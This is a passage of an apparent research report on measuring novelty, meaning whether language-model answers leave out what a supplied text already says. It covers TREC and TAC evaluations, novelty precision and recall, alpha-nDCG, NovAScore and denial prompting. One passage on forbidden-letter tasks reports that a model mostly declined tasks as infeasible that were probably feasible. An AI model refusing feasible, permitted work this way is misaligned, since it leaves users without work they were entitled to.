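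The F score also rewards systems for returning too much. If a system returns S sentences, M of them new, and there are N new sentences in total, F equals 2M/(S + N). Adding a batch of sentences raises F whenever the share of new ones in the batch is above F/2. A system with an F score of 80% can therefore improve it by adding a batch in which only 45% of the sentences are new. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can mislead anyone who compares methods by F alone.

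They propose a measure that counts errors instead. A system that returns everything scores 0, since it makes one error for each redundant item, and a perfect system scores 1. Similarity scored 0.26 on the 2003 sentences, 0.16 on the 2004 sentences and 0.08 on the news articles. Overlap scored 0.23, 0.16 and 0.02. The word-based methods therefore removed at most about a quarter of the errors made by a system that returns everything.

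Soboroff and Harman found similar results across the 2004 track. When systems had only novelty to judge, most labelled nearly every relevant sentence as new and scored just above the baseline. When they also had to find the relevant sentences, they returned 41% of all sentences as both relevant and new, compared with 8.4% for the assessors.

### From shared words to meaning

Textual entailment comes closer to the definition of "covered". An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the notice is the premise, a candidate is covered when it follows from the notice. Researchers later applied entailment to novelty detection. For example, Saikh, Ghosal and colleagues applied it to whole documents in a paper that cites Schiffman and McKeown's *Context and Learning in Novelty Detection* (2005).

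Entailment suits this test because it is directional. "3 May" entails "early May", but not the reverse. Entailment also distinguishes a correction from a repeat, because "The bridge closes on 3 June" contradicts the notice. For the reopening date, however, the premise has to include both relevant sentences. The model also has to do the arithmetic and assume that the bridge opens when the repairs end, which doesn't strictly follow.

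Embeddings, the vectors that dense retrievers use, can match "closure begins" with "closes" even though the words differ. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the notice or the candidate is more specific. Two sentences that differ only in the month may also get very similar vectors. Search systems had the same trouble distinguishing documents that differed only in a negation. Embeddings are therefore better suited to finding passages that might cover a candidate than to deciding whether they do.

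A general language model can judge whether something is new if a prompt explains what counts as new. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) built such a judge at the bank JPMorgan Chase to audit question-answering tools that search documents and write an answer from what they find. Their system lists the topics that the answer and its sources already cover, searches for material on other topics, and uses GPT-4.1 to label each document the search returns. The main labels are new topic, subtopic, redundant and irrelevant, and the first two count as new.

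The bank tested the judge on two tools in live use. Joshi and colleagues took 180 documents that the judge had marked as new, and three people checked whether each one added a relevant fact to the original answer. A majority agreed that 73.9% of the documents did. The remaining 26.1% may include irrelevant documents as well as repeats, since the annotators had only two options. The sample included no documents that the judge had rejected, so it can't show how much new information the judge threw away.

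Different models don't fully agree either. Joshi and colleagues replayed 1,000 of the judge's decisions from public benchmarks. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict of new or not new 94.0% of the time when it judged the same document again. GPT-5.5 was slightly more consistent with itself, at 95.7%, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.41. When all four labels had to match, agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 59.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54.1% for GPT-5.4 mini.

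### How much detail makes something new

The *Re:CAP* judge follows written rules about how large a difference must be to count. A topic must be a type of information, not a single example, and must deserve its own paragraph. If the list already contains the countries that have won the World Cup, a document about one country's win is redundant. If it contains Sauron's creation of the One Ring, the Ring's forging in Mount Doom is also redundant, because it only adds detail. In doubtful cases, the judge must choose "redundant".

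These rules suit an audit that reports which broad topics a search missed, but they would be wrong for a reader who wants new facts. For example, someone who knows that several countries have won the World Cup doesn't necessarily know that Uruguay has. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a finer standard for uses such as fact-checking.

In another of their tests, three people and the judge reached opposite verdicts on the same document. The question was about how COVID-19 affects children, and the document gave laboratory findings specific to children that the answer lacked. All three annotators said the document added new information. The judge folded those findings into a broader topic on its list, so it called the document redundant. Both verdicts are defensible because the annotators had to look for any substantive new fact, including a new number or name, and the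 judge for a new type of information.

Even a single system can be inconsistent about what counts as already covered. Under the judge's rules, more detail on the same aspect is redundant. A later step merges duplicate topics, and its prompt has the model keep a label that adds "specificity" but merge labels that add only minor detail. A model could reasonably apply those instructions in different ways.

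Atomic facts are a finer unit than topics, but they don't always settle whether a statement is already covered. Zhao and colleagues compare "I frightened the cat, and it ran away" with "I frightened the cat, so it ran away". The second sentence describes the same two events but adds that one caused the other, which is arguably a third fact. They also doubt that anyone could isolate the emotional difference between "murdered" and "savagely killed" as a separate fact.

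### What "already said" leaves open

The meaning of an instruction to leave out what has already been said therefore depends on at least three choices: what unit to compare, how much inference to allow, and how much new detail makes a statement new. The table shows which bridge facts belong in the answer under different choices.

| Standard | What counts as new |
|---|---|
| Sentences, compared by wording | All five candidates |
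| Sentences, compared by meaning with one notice sentence at a time | Reopening date, whole bus sentence, cost, cyclists |
| Sentences, including what follows from the notice as a whole | Whole bus sentence, cost, cyclists |
| Atomic facts, including what follows from the notice as a whole | Bus timetable, cost, cyclists |
| Types of information, as in *Re:CAP* | Cost and cyclists, if the timetable is only more detail about the buses |

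This report uses the standard in the fourth row to define the set difference A \ S, but a user who types "tell me only what's new" hasn't chosen that standard. If a model includes the reopening date, the answer alone doesn't show whether it failed to make the inference or took "said" to mean "explicitly stated". The same problem arises if it omits the timetable, because it may have overlooked it or treated it as a detail of the diversion.

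When an answer has to avoid repeating itself as well as the supplied text, whether a statement is already covered also depends on order. If "early May" comes first and "3 May" second, both add information. In the reverse order, only "3 May" does. Pehcevski and colleagues show the same effect with a list of five nested parts of a document. Three lie inside another part on the list, but only two lie inside a part listed earlier.

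Some answers fail under every standard in the table. One that says "The bridge closes on 3 May" repeats the notice, and one that omits the rule for cyclists leaves out new information. These cases give the clearest evidence of whether a model can follow the constraint. In disputed cases, a tester has to state the standard in the prompt before counting the answer as wrong.

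## Scoring an answer for what it adds

Once a tester has fixed a standard for "already said", every atomic fact in an answer gets a verdict. Two fractions turn those verdicts into scores for the whole answer. Let G be the set of facts in the answer, with A and S as before. Novelty precision is the share of the answer's facts that are new, and novelty recall is the share of the relevant new facts that the answer contains:

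$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \setminus S|}{|G|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap (A \setminus S)|}{|A \setminus S|}$$

Repeating the notice lowers precision, and leaving out something new lowers recall. The table scores four answers to the request about the bridge.

| Answer | Facts | New facts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five candidates | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
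| The repair cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The repair cost and the rule for cyclists | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| The notice, word for word | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 ranks the first answer higher, even though only the second avoids repeats. How often this happens depends on v, the share of the relevant facts that are new. An answer that lists everything scores 2v/(1 + v), just like a TREC system that returned every sentence. An answer with no repeats and a recall of r scores 2r/(1 + r), which is higher only if r is greater than v. For the bridge, v is one half, so an answer with no repeats scores higher if it includes two of the three new facts. If the notice covered only a tenth of the relevant facts, such an answer would need more than nine tenths of the new ones to score higher than an answer that lists everything. A tester therefore has to report precision and recall separately.

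Precision takes much less work to measure, because it needs only the answer and the supplied text. Recall also needs a list of everything relevant, which someone has to write. Neither score measures whether a fact is true. If a model invents a toll for the bridge, its precision goes up, because the notice doesn't mention a toll. If nothing new is left to say, the correct answer contains no facts and both fractions become 0/0, so a tester has to mark those cases separately as right or wrong.

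### Credit that shrinks with repetition

Search researchers ran into a similar problem with ranked lists. The usual scores judge each document by itself, so a search engine that returns ten copies of one good page can get full marks. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, proposed a score named α-nDCG that reduces the credit for repeats. They divide information into nuggets, which are facts or other properties that a document either has or lacks. The gain from the document d_k at rank k is

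$$G[k] = \sum_i J(d_k,i)\,(1-\alpha)^{r_{i,k-1}}$$

where J is 1 if the document contains nugget i and 0 if it doesn't, and r_{i,k−1} is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain the same nugget. If α is 0, repeats earn full credit. If α is 1/2, a nugget is worth 1 the first time, 1/2 the second time and 1/4 the third.

In one example, a reader searches an archive of newspaper articles for a cruise line, and the nuggets are the answers to six questions about the company. The first article answers two of the questions, and the next two articles each repeat one of those answers. The scoring method divides each article's gain by log₂(1 + k), where k is the article's rank, because readers need more effort to reach lower ranks. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order.

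| Rank | Gain | Gain in the best order | Running total | Best running total | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.315 | 3.262 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 2.440 | 3.762 | 0.649 |

All three articles are relevant, so a score that only counted relevant documents would be perfect at every rank.

Repeats get some credit because judges make mistakes. Clarke and colleagues define α as the probability that a document contains a nugget that the judge found in it. A reader who has seen one such document still lacks the fact with probability 1 − α, so a second document is useful as a backup. For a collection where automatic patterns were right about 36% of the time, they suggest setting α to 0.36, which makes the first repeat worth 0.64 times as much as the first mention. They also accept that repetition can help readers by making them more confident that something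 is true.

Placing the supplied text above the first item on the list adapts the formula to an exclusion constraint. Every fact in the notice then counts as having appeared once already. If α is 1/2, the five bridge candidates score 1/2, 1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1. If α is 1, they score 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which fits the request better because the user has read the notice and doesn't need its facts repeated.

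Clarke and colleagues also showed that the choice of score can change which methods look good. Pseudo-relevance feedback, a common technique, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It improved results when repeats earned full credit. At α = 0.5 the improvement disappeared, and at higher values the scores fell below those of the ordinary search, though not significantly. This makes sense because the method looks for more documents like the ones it has already found.

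### Summaries for a reader who knows the story

Update summarization is the task closest to the bridge request. NIST's *DUC 2007 Update Summary Task* (2007) describes a reader who follows a news story and is annoyed that most articles repeat what the reader already knows. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC), another series of shared tests run by NIST, took up the task the following year.

In NIST's *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (2008), human writers receive twenty articles on a topic, in two batches of ten, and summarise each batch in at most 100 words. The second summary is for someone who has read all the articles in the first batch, not just the first summary. It should concentrate on new information, including corrections to earlier reports.

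Sometimes a correction makes sense only alongside the old information. *Write Summary Step-by-Step* (2024) covers a related task, stepwise summarization, in which each new summary continues the previous one and the reader doesn't need to know the story already. In one example, a character says she can go on working and later can't concentrate, so according to the paper the addition needs a sentence that marks the change. An update that says the closure has moved "from 3 May to 3 June" also repeats a date from the notice, and a strict count of covered facts would penalise it for that.

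TAC scored content with the Pyramid method. Four people summarise the same articles, and assessors divide their summaries into content units, which are similar to atomic facts. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) gives an example about a trapped Russian submarine. The fact that the vessel was trapped underwater appeared in all four summaries, so it had a weight of 4, while its location in eastern Russia appeared in only one. A candidate summary with one unit of weight 4 and two of weight 1 has a total of 6. The human summaries averaged eight units, so this total is divided by the combined weight of the eight heaviest units, which is 18, for a score of 0.33.

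The 2008 test covered 48 topics, and 33 teams took part. Assessors also rated how well each summary met the reader's request and how readable it was, each from 1 to 5.

| Measure | People, first summary | People, update | Systems, first summary | Systems, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | 0.663 | 0.630 | 0.260 | 0.204 |
| Meets the request | 4.620 | 4.625 | 2.324 | 2.024 |
| Readability | 4.786 | 4.800 | 2.347 | 2.337 |

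The systems' updates were just as readable as their first summaries but had significantly worse content, with a Pyramid score about a fifth lower. Updates written by people did not differ significantly from their first summaries on any measure. The second batch of articles therefore doesn't seem to have been much harder to summarise, and the results fit the idea that the systems had trouble leaving out old news.

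The Pyramid score can't confirm this, though. Its content units come from human updates, which were supposed to leave out old news, so a repeated fact normally adds nothing to the score. The only penalty for repetition is that it uses up some of the 100 words. A system that spends half its summary on old facts can get the same score as one that spends half on new but trivial details. The method measures something close to novelty recall, with more credit for important facts, but not precision.

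NIST's baseline, which copied the opening of the newest article, shows that recent text isn't necessarily informative. It had the highest readability score of the automatic entries, at 3.333, but its Pyramid score was 0.163, compared with an average of 0.232 for all the systems.

### Daily reports on disasters

Later tasks penalised repetition more directly. TREC's Temporal Summarization track, which ran from 2013 to 2015, asked systems to follow a stream of news about an emergency. A system earned credit for each nugget only once and lost credit for every item that added nothing new and relevant (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023, *CrisisFACTS*). In total, the track matched about 20,000 sentences to 3,700 nuggets from 46 events.

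McCreadie and Buntain's own project, CrisisFACTS, ran at TREC in 2022 and 2023. Systems read online news and posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, then listed the important new developments for each day of a disaster. In the second year, described in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023) collected up to 32 top items per day from each system, merged near-duplicates, and had NIST assessors label the facts in the combined list. A fact was "redundant" if it had appeared earlier in the same day's list and "lagged" if it had appeared on a previous day. Including a lagged fact is closer to repeating a supplied text.

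The published counts for ten disasters total about 12,300 labels, 18% of them "redundant" and 17% "lagged". On the third day after the Beirut explosion, 154 of the 300 labels were "lagged". These figures describe the combined list, not any single system, because two systems may each have reported the same fact once. Merging similar items beforehand also removed many of the most obvious repeats.

*Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) scores a useful fact 1, a redundant one 0.5, and a lagged or poorly expressed one 0. Comprehensiveness is the total score of the facts a system matched, divided by the number of facts with a score above zero. "Redundancy" is the same total divided by the number of facts the system matched. Despite the name, a higher value means less repetition. A system that matched two useful facts, one redundant fact and one lagged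 fact would get a redundancy score of 2.5/4, or 0.625.

Scoring is lenient for partly new statements, as it was in the Novelty track. If part of an item repeats the previous day's news and another part is useful, the whole item counts as useful.

Some entries also used early large language models. Pereira (2023) used GPT-3 to summarise the results of a search engine. In the 2022 manual assessment, this system's summaries covered the important facts best but were highly redundant. According to an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2023), an entry the next year combined GPT-3.5-turbo with a model that reordered the search results, and it reduced redundancy while covering more. Better selection of the source material may explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show how well the language model itself avoided repetition.

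### Checking each unit automatically

Human assessors are slow and expensive, which is a reason to give the whole job to a language model. *NOVASCORE* (Ai, Gong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic measure that compares a document with earlier ones. GPT-4o first splits the document into content units. For each unit, the system then retrieves up to five units from a database of earlier documents whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it.

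Ai and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether the unit is new. The simplest counts it as old if the search finds anything. The second joins the retrieved units into one premise and has GPT-4o judge whether the unit follows from it. The third generates three questions that the unit answers, tries to answer them from the earlier units, and compares the combined answer with the original.

The final score also reflects how important each unit is. A unit counts as salient if GPT-4o mentions it in a summary of the document. With N_i equal to 1 for a new unit and S_i equal to 1 for a salient one, the score for n units is

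$$\text{NovAScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,\bigl(w_s S_i + w_{ns}(1-S_i)\bigr)$$

The weight w_s for salient units is 1. The weight w_ns for the others depends on the share of salient units, p_s:

$$w_{ns} = \min\bigl(1,\ (p_s - 0.5)^3 + 0.7\bigr)$$

These are the settings for one of the two public collections, and on the other Ai and colleagues gave all units the same weight.

Suppose an answer includes all five bridge candidates, and a summary of it mentions the closing date, the reopening and the repair cost. Half of the six facts are then salient, so w_ns is 0.7. The cost contributes 1, and the timetable and the rule for cyclists contribute 0.7 each, so the score is 2.4/6, or 0.4. With equal weights the score would be 3/6, which is the novelty precision.

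Ai and colleagues compared the measure with human judgement on 500 news articles from each of two public collections, and on a private set of 32 articles in which two people had labelled every unit. The public collections label only whole articles. One of them, APWSJ, comes from Zhang, Callan and Minka's study of redundancy.

| How the system checks a unit | Accuracy on units | Correlation with scores from human labels, 32 articles | Correlation with article labels, TAP-DLND | Correlation with article labels, APWSJ |
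|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 83% | 0.748 | 0.545 | 0.447 |
| Entailment | 94% | 0.920 | 0.626 | 0.476 |
| Questions | 91% | 0.843 | 0.508 | 0.422 |

Entailment did best throughout. The correlation of 0.920 is for scores without salience. Including salience lowers it to 0.835, partly because GPT-4o and the annotators often disagreed about which units mattered. The correlations for whole articles are lower, which isn't surprising because a single label has to cover everything in an article.

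The strong result on the 32 articles doesn't account for facts that GPT-4o failed to extract. People and the automatic checks judged the same units, all of which GPT-4o had extracted. The annotators found no incorrect units, but Ai and colleagues didn't measure how many facts GPT-4o had missed. If it misses a repeated fact, the document looks more novel than it is.

Their units are also larger than atomic facts, since each contains all the facts needed to convey a single message, so the half-new sentence about the buses could easily remain a single unit. The search step might also retrieve only one of the two sentences that give the reopening date. Because the notice is short, a tester could use all of it as the premise to avoid this problem.

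Automatic judges may also overrate novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) had language models rate research ideas on a five-point scale after reading related papers. None of the models correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel", and most ratings were 3 or 4. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared model judges with human experts. The judges gave high novelty scores to research questions written by models, while the experts often saw them as small variations on the background paper.

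Similarity scores didn't reveal the problem in that second comparison. Under two embedding models, the questions human researchers had pursued were closer to the background papers than the narrow ones the language models wrote. Judging whether an idea is original is much vaguer than deciding whether a notice gives a bus route, so the same bias may not affect atomic facts. If it does, novelty precision will come out too high. Model judges also tend to miss omissions, which is a separate problem for recall.

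### How much current models repeat

No one appears to have published a test that gives current models a text, tells them to answer only with what the text lacks, and scores the facts in their answers. There don't seem to be any results for current models on TAC-style update summaries either. The nearest evidence comes from studies of repetition in other settings.

In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) measured repetition in a system with no exclusion constraint. The system used a language model with 70 billion parameters to extract information from 167,034 patient histories and produced 2.51 billion tokens. Only 10.9% of these were unique content, including the original histories. Most of the repetition came from the software rather than the model. When the software saved the records, it pasted in copies of the histories, which made up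 67.5% of the tokens.

The model's free text was repetitive too. Of its 467 million tokens, 64% belonged to strings the model had already produced elsewhere. Duplicates made up 70.6% of the tokens in recommendations but almost none of those in patient summaries. Each patient had only one summary, while the recommendations followed templates that the model could fill with the same phrases repeatedly.

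Those figures count identical strings, not facts. The same recommendation for two patients gives two different pieces of information, and both may be correct. The main count also misses paraphrases, although including near-identical wording made little difference in a sample. So the study is strong evidence of the model's phrasing habits, but weaker evidence of how often it would tell one reader the same thing twice.

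*KnowSim* gets closer to that question by simulating users and tracking what they know. It breaks a topic into information units and records which ones depend on others. The simulated user may be unaware of a unit, struggle with it, be partly familiar with it, or know it well. A good explanation moves the user up one level on that unit if they understand the prerequisites and the reply doesn't overload them.

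The measure of interest is delivery calibration, the harmonic mean of a precision P and a recall R:

$$P = \frac{\sum_t |A_t|}{\sum_t |E_t|} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\sum_t |A_t|}{\sum_t |Z_t|}$$

Here E_t is the set of units the assistant explains in turn t, Z_t is the set of units the user is ready to learn, and A_t is the set of explained units on which the user makes progress. This precision is stricter than novelty precision because an explanation that is new to the user can still fail if it comes too early.

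The researchers tested nine models, with reasoning turned off, on 30 mathematics problems and 30 expert questions. The table shows delivery calibration for users at three levels of knowledge.

| Model | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.092 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.093 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
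| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.092 |

The formula makes high scores nearly impossible, which helps explain why all of these are so low. A unit that the user is ready to learn counts in the denominator of R on every turn until they learn it. If ten units each need one explanation, and an assistant teaches one per turn without repeating itself, its precision is 1, but its recall is 10/(10 + 9 + … + 1), or 0.18, and its delivery calibration is only 0.31. The measure is better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is.

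For novices, 65% of the explained units came before the user had the necessary background or when the user was already overloaded. For advanced users, 89% of the explained units were ones the user already knew well, and only 3% led to any progress.

The 89% is hard to interpret without a baseline, however. Advanced users started out knowing most of the material and gained less than one step per conversation on average, while novices gained between 12 and 16. A model that ignored what users knew would also have given the advanced ones mostly redundant explanations, so the figure shows that they heard a lot they already knew, but not how well the models avoided redundancy. The models also had to infer the user's knowledge from the conversation, whereas a prompt with a notice already contains everything to be excluded.

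The simulation is only a rough guide to what real people think. The researchers checked it against 705 conversations with human users. When the human results clearly favoured one assistant over another, the simulation matched them about 73% of the time across all its measures. For delivery calibration alone, the figures were 67% on mathematics and 64% on the expert questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

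Asking users how much they liked an answer wouldn't solve the problem either. In the mathematics sessions, people who rated the interaction higher tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27).

The TAC articles would allow a more direct test. A current model could be given both batches and asked to summarise the second, once with an instruction to leave out everything in the first and once without it. The difference in novelty precision would show how much the instruction reduced repetition, and the difference in recall would show how much new information it caused the model to lose. This would extend Rana's comparison of P0 and P1 from single words to facts.

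## Asking for more when the list of used items grows

People who get a list of ideas from a language model often ask for more, with none of the earlier ones repeated. Each answer then joins the excluded set, so every request rules out more than the last. If a_t is the answer in round t, then

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{a_t\}$$

and S_t also rules out anything that restates an item in it. Suppose someone asks for ways to warn drivers about the bridge closure and gets road signs, radio announcements and text messages. Ten rounds later the model suggests "SMS notifications". It may have lost track of the list. It may have taken the list into account but not recognised SMS notifications as text messages. Or it may have had few other ideas left. The answer looks the same in each case, so an experiment can only separate these causes if its design rules some of them out.

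### Four thousand research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran into this problem on a large scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as factuality and coding. The prompt included six example ideas, ten related papers and the titles of all ideas generated so far, with an instruction not to repeat earlier ideas.

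An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier idea on the topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and their running total levelled off. Ideas can evidently repeat one another and still look original to a reader, since human experts rated the best of these ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale.

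Because the fall was gradual, the repeats probably began well before the ideas ran out, although averaging over seven topics would also smooth out sudden drops. A model that obeyed the list perfectly would produce only new ideas until it ran out, and then none. If it instead ignored the list and picked at random from 200 equally likely ideas, the chance that its next idea was new would fall gradually. After n ideas, that chance would be (1 − 1/200)^n, which is 61% after 100 ideas, 8% after 500 and 0.7% after 1,000.

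The duplicate count becomes less reliable as the list grows, because each new idea is compared with more earlier ones and false matches become more likely. If two different ideas had a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.8, an idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The model also saw only the titles of its earlier ideas, and two very different titles can describe the same project. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model lost track of its earlier ideas, failed to recognize near-duplicates or ran out of new ideas.

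### Answers that are easier to compare

Names make the comparison simpler, since a person is either on the list or not. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models for short texts about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist. In one version they kept asking for someone new and told the model to exclude everyone it had already named. In 22% of the rounds the model failed to add a new valid name, mostly because it repeated an excluded one.

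Missed near-duplicates can't explain much of this. Valid answers hadn't run out either, since all the models combined named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. It is less clear whether the models could recall the rest. Some produced many invalid names (71% for Qwen 2.5), as one would expect if they were running out of names they could recall.

The exclusions still helped. With ten ordinary requests, models gave an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names per prompt. Asking for someone new in successive rounds, with or without a list of exclusions, produced a median of 83 to 85 more names in total across the prompts, while asking for several names in one answer produced 51 more. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) also found that answers were more varied, and of comparable quality, when a model could see its earlier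 answers than when it answered independently. Near-duplicates are common when models can't see their earlier answers, and *NoveltyBench* (2025) found a lack of diversity in all twenty models it tested.

Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, showed ten models a competition problem with one to five known solutions and asked for a different one. When the prompt contained more solutions, the answers were more often correct but less often new. With at most five solutions listed, the models are unlikely to have lost track of them. More likely, they adapted what they had just read, or the list already included the methods they knew best. The solutions appeared in the order in which people had posted them online, and the earlier ones were often the most common.

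For some prompts, Ye and colleagues held back further human solutions, so a different answer certainly existed, but this doesn't show that the model could have found it. Their standard for "different" was generous, since a much simpler version of a listed solution could count as new. They used language models to judge the answers.

### Banning what the model has just done

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, turned the repeated request into a procedure called denial prompting. It forces a model to solve the same programming problem in new ways:

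1. GPT-4 writes a program that solves the problem.
2. GPT-4 identifies the program's techniques from a fixed list that includes loops, recursion and sorting. It does this without seeing the earlier conversation.
3. The system picks one of these techniques at random, skipping any that it has already banned, and adds the ban to the problem.
4. GPT-4 solves the problem again in the same conversation, and the cycle repeats for up to five rounds.

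The new ban comes from the set difference T_t \ C_{t−1}, where T_t is the set of techniques in program t and C_{t−1} is the set of existing bans. This difference is easy to compute because both sets contain labels from a short fixed list. For one problem, about pairing numbers to make points on a plane, the successive bans were on for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples.

Lu and colleagues applied this to 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and gave each version of each problem to several models, including GPT-4. The table shows GPT-4's results.

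| Bans | Problems | Followed every ban | Passed the tests | Did both | Implied rate per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 100% | 16% | 16% | |
| 1 | 199 | 75% | 12% | 8% | 75% |
| 2 | 198 | 46% | 7% | 4% | 68% |
| 3 | 194 | 33% | 5% | 2% | 69% |
| 4 | 176 | 26% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| 5 | 97 | 14% | 2% | 0% | 68% |

The last column is the t-th root of the compliance rate with t bans. This is how often GPT-4 would follow each ban if all bans were equally hard and failures were independent. This per-ban rate barely changes between two bans and five. Breaking each ban about three times in ten is enough to produce the fall from 75% to 14%, so GPT-4 needn't have lost track of the longer lists. The comparison is rough because the rows contain different problems. A problem dropped out when the system found no unbanned technique in GPT-4's latest program, usually because the program relied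 entirely on banned ones.

The bans pushed GPT-4 towards unusual methods. The share of its techniques that appeared in none of 30 human solutions to the same problem rose from 4.5% with no bans to 15.3% with five. But with five bans, only about two of the 97 programs passed the tests, and both broke at least one ban.

Perhaps some of these versions had no reasonable solution. Lu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 lacked creativity, because with only a few bans, existing human programs both passed the tests and followed every ban much more often than GPT-4's programs did. Part of that gap arises because the researchers collected only human programs that already passed the tests. With more than three bans, the human rate was also close to zero, but the programmers had written their solutions without knowing about the bans and might have found others if asked. GPT-4 therefore missed solutions that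 existed in the early rounds, but its failures in the later rounds could reflect either disobedience or a shortage of workable programs.

Denial prompting is also a hard test because it bans whatever the model naturally does first. In Rana's experiment with single words, such bans failed most often.

### Gradual or abrupt

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measures how compliance changes as requirements pile up. The study gave 15 models prompts with between 1 and 12 requirements, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, such as word counts, alphabetical order and forbidden words. With k requirements, the average pass rate for each one, r(k), and the chance of meeting all of them, P(k), were roughly

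$$r(k) = 0.720 \times 0.922^{\,k-1} \qquad\qquad P(k) = e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

With one, four and eight requirements, the first formula gives 72%, 56% and 41% for compliance with each instruction, and the second gives 69%, 23% and 5% for full compliance. Full compliance falls fast but smoothly, because each added requirement removes about 31% of the remaining successes. The paper describes this decline as a phase transition, but the formula has no threshold.

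Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so small risks compounded. But multiplying the average success rates underestimates full compliance. An independent 41% chance of meeting each of eight requirements would give full compliance only 0.08% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. The averages combine strong and weak models and easy and hard prompts, and most of the successes come from the easier cases.

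GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, met 98% of requirements when given one at a time, 80% when given eight together and 53% when given twelve. Its chance of meeting every requirement first fell below half at seven requirements. Claude Opus 4.7's fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached that point at three or fewer. Some failures were due more to the output limit than to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when the researcher raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

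These prompts combine different kinds of requirements, whereas a list of used ideas adds items to a single ban. Models followed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only requirement and about 87% of the time when there were at least seven others. So models mostly still follow a short ban when they have other requirements to meet, but the study didn't test what happens when the ban itself gets longer.

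Forbidden letters caused many more failures, and the study sorted these by what went wrong.

| Model | Failures | Letter used in the content | Letter used while restating the rule | Declined as infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 30 | 3 |
| All 15 models | 5,267 | 4,022 | 210 | 989 |

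The remaining 46 failures came from the treatment of capital letters. When GPT-5.5 failed, it had nearly always declined the task in an explanation that contained the forbidden letter. The benchmark already excluded combinations proven impossible, so many of these tasks were probably feasible. Claude Opus 4.7 often broke the rule by restating it, for example by saying that the answer would contain no letter "k". The same thing can happen with a list of used ideas. If a model writes "I have left out radio announcements, as you asked", a simple word check would count a repeat even though the model did not offer the idea again.

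These categories are hard to apply automatically. The first version of the classifier found only eight restatements, and a manual check found more among the answers it had labeled ordinary failures. In 71% of the ordinary failures, the letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the answer. If models had followed the rule at first and then forgotten it as they wrote, the first violation would usually have come later.

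### Moving away from obvious ideas

A prompt can tell the model to avoid whole categories of obvious ideas instead of listing the ones already used. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 prompts on 81 design tasks, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. Four of the prompts used a method called category negation. In one version, the model generates ideas, sorts them into categories and looks for ideas outside those categories. A simpler version asks the model to go beyond conventional categories.

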